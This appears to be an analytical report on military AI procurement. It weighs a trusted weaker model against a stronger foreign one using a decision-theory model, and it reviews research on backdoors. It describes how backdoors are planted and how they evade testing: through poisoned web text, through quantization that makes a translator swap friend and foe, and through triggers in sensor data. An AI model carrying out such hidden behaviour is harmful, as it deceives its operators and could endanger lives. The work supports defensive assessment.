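# Choosing between a trusted weaker model and a stronger foreign one for military AI

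## The options and what can go wrong with each

Armed forces are adopting large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to analyse intelligence, draft documents and compare plans. Very few states can build the best of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China. Any other state that wants the strongest model must therefore use a foreign one, or else accept a usually weaker model whose development it can vouch for.

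Suppose a medium-sized state's air-defence staff want a model to help them plan. The model would read radar reports, intelligence summaries and stock lists, then propose where to place missile batteries, which sites to protect first and how many interceptors to hold back. Officers would check the proposals and give the orders. The state has a strong ally, home to the best developers, and a technically advanced rival that also makes good models, some of which anyone can download. The rival would gain a great deal from a flaw in the state's plans.

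Choosing the trusted weaker model is also risky because of the capability gap, the difference in military usefulness between it and the strongest model on offer. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries takes on a security deficit it cannot tolerate, since attackers will get near-leading models through theft, tricks that defeat safeguards, or open releases.

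### What a model is made of

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A computer runs the model on a vast body of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can tell everything the model will do by reading them. Later training on smaller sets of examples teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. When a developer trains an existing model further to make a new one, the existing model is called the base model.

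Whoever holds a model's weights can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sets the terms on which others use it. Open-weight models are published for anyone to download, usually without the training data, so users can run them but cannot trace how they were made. Self-hosting, which means running a model on machines the user controls, takes a lot of equipment. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four specialised chips to run it.

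Provenance is the record of who made a model, from what data and earlier models, and who has been able to alter it since. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, describe EdgeRunner Medium, a military model that their company, EdgeRunner AI, made by further training Mistral Small 3.2, from the French developer Mistral AI. Its provenance has several layers: the text that Mistral gathered, Mistral's own model, EdgeRunner's later training, vLLM (the software that loads the weights and returns answers), and the machines and chips that other companies made. An officer who trusts EdgeRunner is therefore also trusting Mistral, the developers of vLLM and the hardware makers.

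The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has drawn up a voluntary list of what suppliers should disclose about these layers, including the companies behind each stage of training, the predecessor model, and a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file). Even in the United States, official guidance for defence buyers on governing training data and tracing models is weak or missing, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), which traced an imaginary AI purchase through the Pentagon's main route for buying software.

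Checking a model's fingerprint only confirms that the model matches its source, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries. If someone altered the model before the developer published it, the fingerprint will still match. The same guidance describes attackers hiding malicious code in the file that packages a model, so that the code runs when the user loads it. File formats that cannot execute code prevent much of that danger, but they don't protect against anything harmful the weights have learned.

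Nearly every country relies on foreign chips for the lowest layer of its AI. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India's national programme has more than 38,000 AI chips, all foreign, and that South Korea's national model project runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

### Five options

The ally's closed model is usually the strongest, but the air-defence staff would have to send their questions to the ally's developer. If they asked where their radar cover is thin, the developer would learn this too. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes the same problem in network security, where a provider gains knowledge of any weakness that a model on its servers finds. Gupta offers an older parallel in India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India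 needs French consent to fit its own weapons.

An ally's open-weight model avoids most of these problems. In August 2025 OpenAI published two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. As *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues, a government can run them on isolated classified machines without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

A rival country may offer a stronger model for free. For a state that considers China a rival, that model could be Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight releases, a field that American firms such as Meta opened up.

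A fourth option is to build a domestic model on a foreign base, as most countries with a national model have done. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to national needs costs single-digit millions of dollars, well below their estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions for domestic machines to run models for government. The adapted model carries a national name and a local developer's signature, but most of its knowledge still comes from the foreign developer's training.

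The last option is to train a domestic model from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Chatham House, whose *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies, describes Apertus as a fully open public model designed to be as easy as possible to audit. RSIS (2026) reports that France's armed forces favour models from Mistral, a French company, over those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost no one can match the leading models this way, since on current trends a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. But better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a determined state can always build a model as capable as those of the previous year.

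### Three hazards

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular input or condition, the trigger, appears. In the air-defence case, the trigger might be an unusual call sign in the flight data. Until that call sign appears, the model drafts sound plans and the staff come to rely on it. Then the model rates one direction of approach as low risk and suggests moving a battery away from it. Testers who never try that call sign see nothing wrong.

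An attacker can plant such behaviour through data poisoning, which means placing chosen material in a model's training data to change what the model does. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that text on a web page that the developer later collects can be enough, so the attacker need not break into the developer's files. An attacker can also take a finished model, train it further on poisoned examples and pass it on.

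Withdrawal happens when a model's supplier, or the supplier's government, ends or restricts access to it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts how an American export order caused a worldwide loss of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Gupta worries more about a gradual form, a "soft kill switch", in which answers slow down, accuracy quietly drops, or an older version replaces the current one. The supplier could deny all of it, and a staff that did not measure its model's performance every week might not notice.

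A state that hosts the model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the supplier or its government decides, and the staff's questions stay in-house. Self-hosting does not remove a backdoor, because the planted behaviour is in the weights that the state installs. An isolated network may stop a compromised model from sending secrets out, but the model can still draft a bad plan, and the backdoor's trigger can arrive in the ordinary data that staff feed in.

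Storing a copy of an open-weight model doesn't guarantee access to later versions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could hold back future generations of Chinese models, and that Washington was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. If Washington extended such limits to its allies, it would have a say over both the closed model and its Chinese replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves and to own enough machines to run them.

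The third hazard is refusals or political slant that the developer built in. Developers train public models to decline questions about weapons and violence, which are a large part of military work. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries and put them to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7 per cent, the highest share. Two American models from OpenAI, GPT 5.2 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, answered 4.2 and 2.9 per cent. The figures overstate the problem in daily use because the team chose queries that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner also sells military models that compete with the ones tested.

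A milder test found few refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models, after removing violent wording from the questions. Some of the refusals would still be awkward for a military user. Two American models declined questions on weapons control status, the orders that tell air-defence crews when they may fire. A Qwen model from China declined questions on the law of neutrality, which the team attributed to political sensitivity about borders and sovereignty.

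Slant is harder to measure than refusals. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a NATO research group that treats political bias in civilian models as a problem for military users. Gupta argues that a buyer cannot fully know whose strategic assumptions shaped a foreign model's answers. In the air-defence case, a slanted model might consistently read the rival's exercises as routine. This could happen without a trigger and without anyone intending harm.

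A state that holds a model's weights can at least try to make it refuse less, whereas a state using a closed model has to ask the developer. FitzGerald and colleagues altered another of their models, based on gpt-oss-20b, and its answer rate on the veterans' queries rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent.

Choosing a domestic model does not remove the problem either. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the latest version of the Swiss model, treats specific military knowledge as generally harmful in a model for the public. Even after the developers removed the model's refusals, it gave no useful military information in the cases they tested, which suggests that it never had the knowledge. An air-defence staff that adopted such a model would have to supply that knowledge.

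The table sets the five options against the three hazards. It describes the kind of exposure and gives no probabilities.

| Option | Backdoor | Withdrawal | Refusals or slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally's closed model | Possible and hard to check, because the state cannot examine the weights and the developer can change them at any time | High, because the developer or its government can end access within a day | High, because only the developer can change what the model declines |
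| Ally's open-weight model | Possible, because an outsider may have poisoned the data; the state can test its own copy for as long as it likes | Low for the copy in hand, though the ally may not release the next version | High at first, but the state can train refusals away |
| Rival's open-weight model | Highest, because the rival has a motive and its own companies set the weights | Low for the copy in hand; the rival may withhold later versions and the ally may object to their use | Fewer refusals in one test, but slant on the rival's own interests is likely and hard to find |
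| Domestic model on a foreign base | Inherited from the base, with the local developer's data as a second way in | Low for the current model; the next one needs a new base | Partly inherited, though the local developer can retrain |
| Domestic model from scratch | Lower, because no foreign developer set the weights, but poisoned data and infiltration remain | Low for the model; the chips are still foreign | The state's own choice, though a civilian model may lack military knowledge |

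### A loyal developer can still be an insecure one

Trusting a developer can mean believing that it would not plant a backdoor in its model, or believing that nobody else could. A state has good reason to believe that a domestic laboratory would not plant one, but the laboratory's nationality is almost no evidence of whether someone else could.

A loyal domestic laboratory can produce a riskier model than an ally's developer if its security is poor. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the ally's developer would plant a backdoor itself, and an independent 2 per cent chance that a rival could slip one past the developer's defences. The chance that the ally's model is compromised is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 per cent. If a small domestic laboratory has only loyal staff but guards its computers and data poorly, the rival might have a 5 per cent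 chance of getting in.

The rival can get into the laboratory by recruiting an employee, stealing a password or corrupting a contractor. It can also poison the laboratory's training data from outside. Military developers are exposed to this because good labelled data are scarce in their field, and *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) warns that they may fall back on open data or existing models that already contain a backdoor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. It advises using trusted sources where possible, but cautions that this does not eliminate all risk.

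The rival's model is hard to trust even if its developer is honest and well defended, because the developer answers to a government. Gupta points to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the security services on demand.

This is why some writers care less about where a model comes from than about whether the state can examine it. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British trade body techUK, argues that a state that cannot test a system under realistic conditions depends on the vendor's word, even if the system sits in a national data centre. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) likewise concludes that states need an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. This advice is sound for all five options, although a good backdoor is designed to pass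 tests.

### How much a failure would cost

Besides planning, the air-defence staff will want to use a model for leave rosters, translation, spare-parts orders and perhaps one day for warning of attack. A planted fault would do very different damage in each use.

Goussac and Boulanin separate operational uses, which bear directly on planning and conducting operations, from support functions such as logistics, health services and personnel. Air-defence planning is an operational use. They made this distinction because operational uses raise particular questions of international law. It needs some adjustment as a guide to security, because an error in a support function, such as a logistics model miscounting interceptor missiles, could also lead to a lost battle.

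How long people have to catch a mistake, and whether they can undo it, matters more. Someone affected by a mistake in a leave roster will complain. Several officers will review a draft plan over hours or days, and one of them may ask why a battery has moved, although they will check less carefully if the model has been right for months. A crew using a targeting or warning system may have only a minute or two. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* describes how, in cyber defence, a trigger in sensor data can make an intrusion detector treat an attack as harmless. An air-warning model with such a backdoor would treat an incoming aircraft the same way. If every radar post used that model, one trigger could make them all miss the aircraft at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

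Refusals also do more harm towards this end of the scale. If a model refuses to draft a letter, an office worker can write it without the model. Johns and colleagues found that the few refusals in their test tended to concentrate in high-consequence situations, such as questions about who may engage a target and on what authority, where an officer has little time to look for the answer elsewhere.

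The state can use different models for different tasks. The break-even probability is the chance of compromise at which the stronger model and the trusted model are equally good choices. It falls as the damage from a failure rises, so a foreign model that is acceptable for the leave roster may be a bad choice for the warning system, even if the chance of a backdoor is the same.

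## A decision model for capability against trust

A short calculation gives the break-even probability from how much each model helps when it works and how much damage a compromised one does. The decision model and all its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real air force. The calculation leaves out price.

Published frameworks for governments are broader. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) compares the options on sovereignty, safety, cost, resources, cultural fit and sustainability. It predicts that governments will mix them, using commercial models for routine work and keeping more control over critical uses. *Sovereign AI* (2025) offers a planning model that includes a country's openness and its sensitivity to risk. Five quantities are enough for the air-defence staff because their question is narrower.

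### The break-even formula

Let vF be the value of the foreign model when it works properly, and vD the value of the domestic one. Staff can use any scale as long as they use the same one throughout. Savage (1972) concedes in *The Foundations of Statistics* that people can seldom write such values down accurately, but adds that this is less of a problem when a simple quantity, such as lives or submarines sighted, is nearly proportional to what they care about. Air-defence planners, for example, might use the number of attacking aircraft they expect to stop.

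Let qF and qD be the chances that the foreign and the domestic model are compromised when it matters, which here means during an attack. Let L be the harm that a compromised model does. The foreign model then works with probability 1 − qF and yields vF, or fails with probability qF and costs L. Weighting each outcome by its chance and adding them gives the model's expected value:

(1 − qF)vF − qF × L = vF − qF(vF + L)

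The sum vF + L appears because a compromised model costs the staff twice. They lose the help they were counting on, and they suffer the harm as well. The same steps give vD − qD(vD + L) for the domestic model, which is therefore the better choice when

qF(vF + L) − qD(vD + L) > vF − vD

On the left is the extra loss to expect from the foreign model's greater exposure. The right-hand side is the capability gap.

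Suppose the foreign model is worth 100 and the domestic one 80, and a compromised model does 300 worth of harm. Compromise would then lower the foreign model's value by 400, from 100 to −300. If the domestic model is certain not to be compromised, the two models have equal expected value when qF, the probability that the foreign model is compromised, satisfies qF × 400 = 20. The break-even probability is therefore 5 per cent. The table shows how it changes with the amount of harm and the domestic model's own chance of compromise.

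| Harm from a compromised model (L) | Chance that the domestic model is compromised (qD) | Break-even chance for the foreign model (qF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 300 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 2% | 6.9% |
| 1,900 | 0 | 1% |

The first row resembles the leave roster, where a bad answer is useless but does little further damage, and the last row resembles the warning system. If the two models and the gap between them stay the same, the staff can accept twenty times as much suspicion for the roster as for the warning system.

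The third row shows how much the domestic model's own security matters. Each percentage point of doubt about the domestic model raises the break-even probability by 0.95 points. With the earlier figures of 3 per cent for the ally's developer and 5 per cent for the badly guarded domestic laboratory, the ally's model is worth 88 and the domestic one 61. The domestic model is then both weaker and riskier, so it has no advantage in this calculation.

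### Why withdrawal costs less than betrayal

A foreign supplier can also cut the staff off. Let w be the chance of that happening when it matters, and suppose the staff have a fallback worth 60, perhaps an older model on their own machines. If the foreign model either works, betrays them or disappears, its expected value is

vF − qF(vF + L) − w(vF − 60)

With w at 5 per cent, the foreign model is worth 94 if its chance of compromise is 1 per cent and 78 if it is 5 per cent. A fully trusted domestic model is still worth 80. The threat of withdrawal lowers the foreign model's value by only 2 points and the break-even probability of compromise from 5 to 4.5 per cent.

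The staff lose 40 points with each withdrawal, the difference between 100 and 60, but 400 with each hidden betrayal. A withdrawal does less damage because the staff know they have lost access. The worldwide loss of access in June 2026 came at short notice, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, but users could see that it had happened. A planning staff in that position would be disrupted briefly and then switch to something else. If the model had a backdoor instead, they would keep using it and move the battery to the wrong place.

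This reasoning depends on having a fallback that works. If the staff have nothing to turn to, the loss from a withdrawal is 100 instead of 40. If they have also forgotten how to plan without a model and lose it during a raid, they could be worse off than if they had never adopted one. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends treating models as replaceable modules in a state-owned structure, with the state controlling versions, routing and final authorisation. In the terms used here, that raises the value of the fallback.

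Gupta's "soft kill switch", a quiet decline in a model's service, is closer to betrayal, because staff who do not notice the decline never switch to the fallback.

The value of w also has to be the chance of withdrawal during a crisis, because a supplier's government may be reliable for years and then disagree with the state about the conflict the state bought the model for.

### What a test is worth

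Suppose the staff put the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent and can run a test that catches 60 per cent of backdoors and raises no false alarms. Of 1,000 such models, fifty would have backdoors, and the test would catch thirty of them and miss twenty. The 950 models without backdoors would all pass. In total, 970 models would pass, twenty of them with backdoors, so passing the test lowers the estimated chance of a backdoor from 5 per cent to about 2.1 per cent.

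If whoever planted the backdoor designed it to evade this kind of test and cut the catch rate to 10 per cent, forty-five of the fifty bad models pass. A pass then lowers the suspicion only to about 4.5 per cent, although the staff see the same result.

Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected benefit of learning something before choosing, a definition that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces to work of the 1950s. At a suspicion of 5 per cent, both models are worth 80 points before any test. If the staff test the foreign model and adopt it only if it passes, each backdoor they catch saves them 380 points, because they get 80 from the domestic model instead of losing 300. The chance of catching one is 3 per cent, so the test is worth 11.4 points. With the lower catch rate, it is worth 1.9. Even a perfect test would be worth only 19, so that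 is the most the staff should give up for any test of this model.

False alarms reduce these figures, though less than missed backdoors do. If the better test also rejected one sound model in ten, the staff would lose 20 points each time, and the test's value would fall from 11.4 to 9.5.

Some tests have no value because no likely result would change the decision. If the staff's suspicion of a rival's model starts at 30 per cent, a pass on the better test should lower it only to just under 15 per cent, which is still three times the break-even probability. They would therefore choose the domestic model whether the rival's model passed or failed. A pass on this test can change their decision only if their suspicion started below about 12 per cent.

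I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under Savage's theory, a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper. The proof concerns only what the decision-maker expects given their own probabilities, so testing can still do harm if those are wrong.

Suppose the staff initially put the chance of a backdoor in the foreign model at 10 per cent, and believe that their test catches 60 per cent of backdoors when it really catches 10 per cent. If the model passes, they lower their estimate to about 4.3 per cent and adopt it. The correct figure is about 9.1 per cent, which makes the foreign model worth only 64, compared with 80 for the domestic model they would have chosen without the test. The staff therefore need to know the test's catch rate against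 backdoors built to evade it before they rely on a pass.

### When nobody can estimate the chance

In practice, the staff may have little basis for the figure for qF assumed so far, since successful backdoors stay hidden and the known cases may be the poorly made ones. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without a reliable figure, and these rules give different answers here.

One rule is to keep maximising expected value using the best available guess of qF. Because the foreign model's value falls linearly as qF rises, a staff with a range of guesses needs only their average. Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable conditions must act as if they had probabilities and maximised expected value. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) compares this result with the alternatives.

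The guess may rest on almost no evidence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises what he calls "incredible certitude", the habit of giving exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions. If one consultant puts qF at 3 per cent and another at 8, the advice reverses, and the staff cannot tell which consultant is right.

Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The foreign model's worst case is −300 and the trusted domestic model's is 80, so the staff choose the domestic one. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes this rule as "intentionally ultra-conservative".

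Minimax regret, a rule Savage proposed in 1951, compares the result of each option with the result of what the staff would have chosen had they known the truth. The difference is called regret. The staff work out the largest regret each option could bring and choose the option for which it is smallest.

| Choice | Value if the foreign model is sound | Value if it is compromised | Largest regret |
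|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model | 100 | −300 | 380 |
| Trusted domestic model | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If the staff choose the foreign model and it is compromised, they get −300 instead of 80, a regret of 380. If they choose the domestic model and the foreign one is sound, their regret is 20. Minimax regret therefore favours the domestic model, as maximin does.

The two rules recommend different choices once there is evidence. Savage's example is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. A person who looks only at the worst outcome replaces the ladder, however many tests it passes. Under this rule, the staff would also reject the foreign model, because an imperfect test can't rule out the outcome of −300.

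Under minimax regret, a good enough test can change the choice. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defines the regret of a rule for acting on evidence as the chance that the rule leads to an error, multiplied by the resulting loss. If the staff adopt the foreign model only after it passes a test that catches 60 per cent of backdoors, their largest regret is 40 per cent of 380, or 152, far above the 20 from choosing the trusted model. The test would have to catch about 95 per cent for adopting the foreign model to have the smaller regret, which is a demanding standard but one that evidence can meet.

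#### Would such caution rule out all foreign equipment?

Any foreign fighter, radar or chip might have been sabotaged. A state that judged every purchase by its worst case would reject nearly all of them, and since almost every country's AI runs on foreign chips, it would have to reject its domestic model too. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected to this rule in general because it lets the worst possible outcome settle a decision, however unlikely that outcome is. Under the rule, a New Yorker with a dull job at home and an excellent offer in Chicago would have to refuse the offer because the flight might crash, and could never cross a street.

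The objection defeats maximin in this form. It also counts against minimax regret if the staff treat every value of qF up to 100 per cent as possible, because the comparison is then 380 against 20 for any foreign product with these stakes.

But a staff that doesn't know qF exactly usually knows something about it. They may have inspected the developer's security, tested their own copy and considered who would gain from planting a fault. Suppose this evidence supports an upper limit on qF but not an exact value. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) defines regret for this case as the largest expected gain from switching from one option to the other, over all the probabilities that remain possible.

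With a ceiling of 8 per cent, the foreign model is worth at least 68, so its largest regret is 12. The domestic model's largest regret is still 20, so the staff should now choose the foreign model. With a ceiling of 15 per cent, the foreign model's largest regret is 40, so they should choose the domestic one. The choice switches at a ceiling of 10 per cent, twice the break-even probability. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives this pattern for choices between a policy of known value and one whose value lies between two bounds. Minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected value on the assumption that the uncertain value is the midpoint of its bounds.

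A state that reasons this way can buy a great deal of foreign equipment. Its engineers can take a foreign truck apart, and a faulty truck does limited harm. They have much more trouble putting a low upper limit on the risk from a rival's language model, which they cannot take apart in the same way. The caution therefore falls mainly, and rightly, on products that are both dangerous and hard to inspect.

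The case for the domestic model also depends on an upper limit for qD. If the staff know nothing about either chance, both models have a worst case of −300, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret favours the foreign model, because its largest regret is 380, against 400 for the domestic model, which might fail when the foreign one would have worked. A government that calls its own model trusted without having examined it therefore cannot cite caution as a reason to choose it.

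#### How far to rely on minimax regret

Savage wrote that the rule is a rule of thumb even at its best. He thought it acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with the losses the serious alternatives could bring, unless the bad cases are almost unbelievable. Giving up 20 to avoid a possible 380 fits that description if the foreign model comes from a rival known to attack the state's networks. It fits less well if the model comes from a friendly developer with strong security.

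One weakness of the minimax regret rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the other two. Suppose the staff are unsure only whether a backdoor is easy or hard to hide from their tests. If it is hard, the ally's model is clean and worth 100. If it is easy, that model has a 12 per cent chance of compromise and is worth 52. The domestic model is worth 80 in both cases. The largest regret is 20 for the domestic model and 28 for the ally's, so the staff choose the domestic one.

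Then a rival publishes a free model worth 110 if hiding is hard and −13 if it is easy. Its largest regret is 93, which rules it out. But it raises the domestic model's largest regret to 30, since the staff could now have had 110, while the ally's model stays at 28. Under the rule, the staff should now switch to the ally's model because of a model they would never use. Savage compares this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys duck instead of chicken. He did not consider this a fatal flaw in a rule that was never claimed to find the best option. It does give a ministry a reason to settle the list of serious candidates before anyone calculates regrets, since a vendor or an official could otherwise steer the result by adding a candidate.

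Disagreement among advisers raises a similar problem. Suppose nineteen engineers put qF at 1 per cent and one intelligence officer puts it at 20 per cent. The domestic model loses 16 points by the engineers' estimate, and the foreign model loses 60 by the officer's. Savage's group version of the rule picks the option whose largest loss, by any member's estimate, is smallest, so the officer's view prevails and the ministry chooses the domestic model. Averaging the twenty estimates gives about 2 per cent and favours the foreign one. Savage himself called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", and noted that members might lie about their estimates to get their way. The rule makes sense if the officer has secret evidence that the others lack, but much less sense if the officer is just more nervous.

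Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that when probabilities are very unclear, people often act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. A staff whose best estimate is 3 per cent might use 6 per cent to be safe. That lowers the foreign model's value from 88 to 76 and makes the domestic model the better choice. The size of this margin is arbitrary, but a minister can see it and ask for the reasons behind it.

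### Many failures at once

The staff can easily underestimate the harm L if they think about one error at a time. Suppose twenty radar posts use a model to warn of attack, and each has a 5 per cent chance of missing a given raid. If the posts fail independently, on average one of them misses the raid, and its neighbours will probably see the aircraft. If all twenty rely on one model with a 5 per cent chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is still one miss per raid, but all the misses fall on the one raid in twenty that no post sees.

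Suppose the aircraft get through when five or more posts miss them. This happens in about one raid in 390 if the posts fail independently, but in one raid in twenty if they use the shared model. The average error rate is the same in both arrangements, so a buyer who compares only that rate would miss the difference.

A common-mode failure is worse than scattered errors because air defence, like most military systems, has spare capacity to absorb a few mistakes. Scattered errors use up a little of that capacity, and officers who notice them can correct for them. A common-mode failure removes all of it at once, before anyone can learn from a smaller mistake.

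An attacker who controls a backdoor's trigger can use it during a raid, whereas an ordinary fault is just as likely to appear on a quiet day. The staff should therefore set L to the harm of losing every post at the worst moment. If that raises L from 300 to 1,900, the break-even probability falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

A shared domestic model can also fail at every post at once, through a backdoor or an unintentional blind spot. Giving the posts different models reduces this danger only if the models do not share faults.

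### The gap on the day of use

The capability gap in the formula is the difference between the two models as the staff use them, when they need them. A ranking from a model's release may be a poor guide to that. With the other numbers unchanged, a gap of 5 points gives a break-even probability of 1.25 per cent and a gap of 40 gives 10 per cent, so misjudging the gap matters as much as misjudging the risk.

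Security officials have to clear a foreign model before it can run on a classified network, and this delay usually narrows the capability gap because the domestic developer keeps working in the meantime. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right that a determined state can match the previous year's models, a foreign model that waits a year for clearance may be no better on arrival than a new domestic one. But the gap widens if the state trains one domestic model and doesn't fund the next.

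Refusals lower the foreign model's value too. If it would be worth 100 when answering every question but declines a quarter of the staff's questions, it is worth about 75. The domestic model, at 80, is then better even with no risk of compromise.

The gap also depends on the task. Two models that differ greatly on hard planning problems may be almost equally good at leave rosters. If the foreign model is worth 100 for rosters and the domestic one 98, the break-even probability of compromise is 2 per cent, even when a compromised model does no further harm. Using a foreign model for a low-stakes task therefore makes sense only if it is noticeably better at that task.

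War also changes the comparison, because an attack may cut a command post's communications. A closed model in an ally's data centre would then be worth nothing to that post, even if it is far ahead in peacetime, while a weaker model running on site would still be worth 80.

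## Experiments on hidden behaviour in models

For their calculation, the air-defence staff need the chance that a model contains a backdoor and the chance that their tests would catch one. Researchers can measure the second by planting backdoors in their own models and seeing which tests find them. These experiments offer much less evidence on the first, because the researchers choose which models get backdoors.

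### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Developers often publish a model with each weight stored as a 16-bit number. Quantization, a form of compression, rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which reduces the model's memory use to about a half or a quarter. An army may have to do this to run a model in a vehicle or on a handheld device, which has little memory and often no link to a data centre.

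Rounding throws away detail, so many different originals lead to the same compressed model, and a harmless original can have the same compressed version as a harmful one. If security staff test the original and a field unit compresses it afterwards, nobody has tested the model that soldiers use. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) calls this the validation-deployment gap.

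In their August study, the team built four models with 1 to 1.3 billion weights that passed its checks before compression and misbehaved after it. Two of them translated English military messages into Ukrainian, and compression made them swap friend and foe, so that a message about hostile personnel at a checkpoint became one about friendly personnel. The other two summarised political texts, and compression shifted their summaries to the political right.

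| Model | What the team measured | Before compression | 8-bit version | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Friend-or-foe terms swapped | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100 | Friend-or-foe terms swapped | 0% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 | Political shift to the right | 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | Political shift to the right | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The team measured political shift by having a separate program place each summary on a left-to-right scale from 0 to 1. The largest shift, 0.33, is a third of that scale. An intelligence officer might not notice it, because a summary's framing can change without an obvious factual error. The original models have a shift of zero only because they were the baseline, so they may not have been neutral. The scoring program may also be biased.

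On a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, the compressed models scored between 2 and 6 points below the originals. Ordinary quality checks might have raised some suspicion, but a staff that expects compression to reduce quality somewhat could easily accept that loss.

Dardini and colleagues used computer-generated radio messages and did not test a live military system. The swaps may have been easier for a model to learn from these messages than from real traffic. The researchers ran each experiment only once and make no claim about models much larger than theirs.

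Testing the compressed version takes little extra work and would have exposed the behaviour in every one of these experiments, provided that the testers counted friend-or-foe errors as well as overall quality. The air-defence staff should therefore test the exact file they intend to install and record its fingerprint, so that nobody substitutes another version later. A buyer may have no rule that requires this. The American guidance that Lugo and Davis examined also gives weak instructions, or none, on when to retrain a model and how to manage changes in its performance.

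An attacker outside the supply chain also has to guess how the user will compress the model. When the team prepared the attack on M2M100 for 8-bit compression but then compressed the model with 4-bit methods, the share of swapped terms fell from 86 per cent to about 6 per cent. With NLLB-200, one 4-bit method still left 46 per cent of terms swapped, while two others left 5 per cent. An insider at the vendor or at the company that installs the model wouldn't have to guess.

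### Poisoned text in public training data

A domestic laboratory that trains a model from scratch still needs a vast amount of text, most of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, so the amount of poisoned text needed would grow with the training data and the largest models would be the hardest to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish when given a trigger phrase and normally without it.

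One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the hidden behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The team found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, except when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They repeated the result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service for customising models.

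These backdoors were simple. Producing gibberish is much easier to learn than moving a missile battery in a plausible way, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many.

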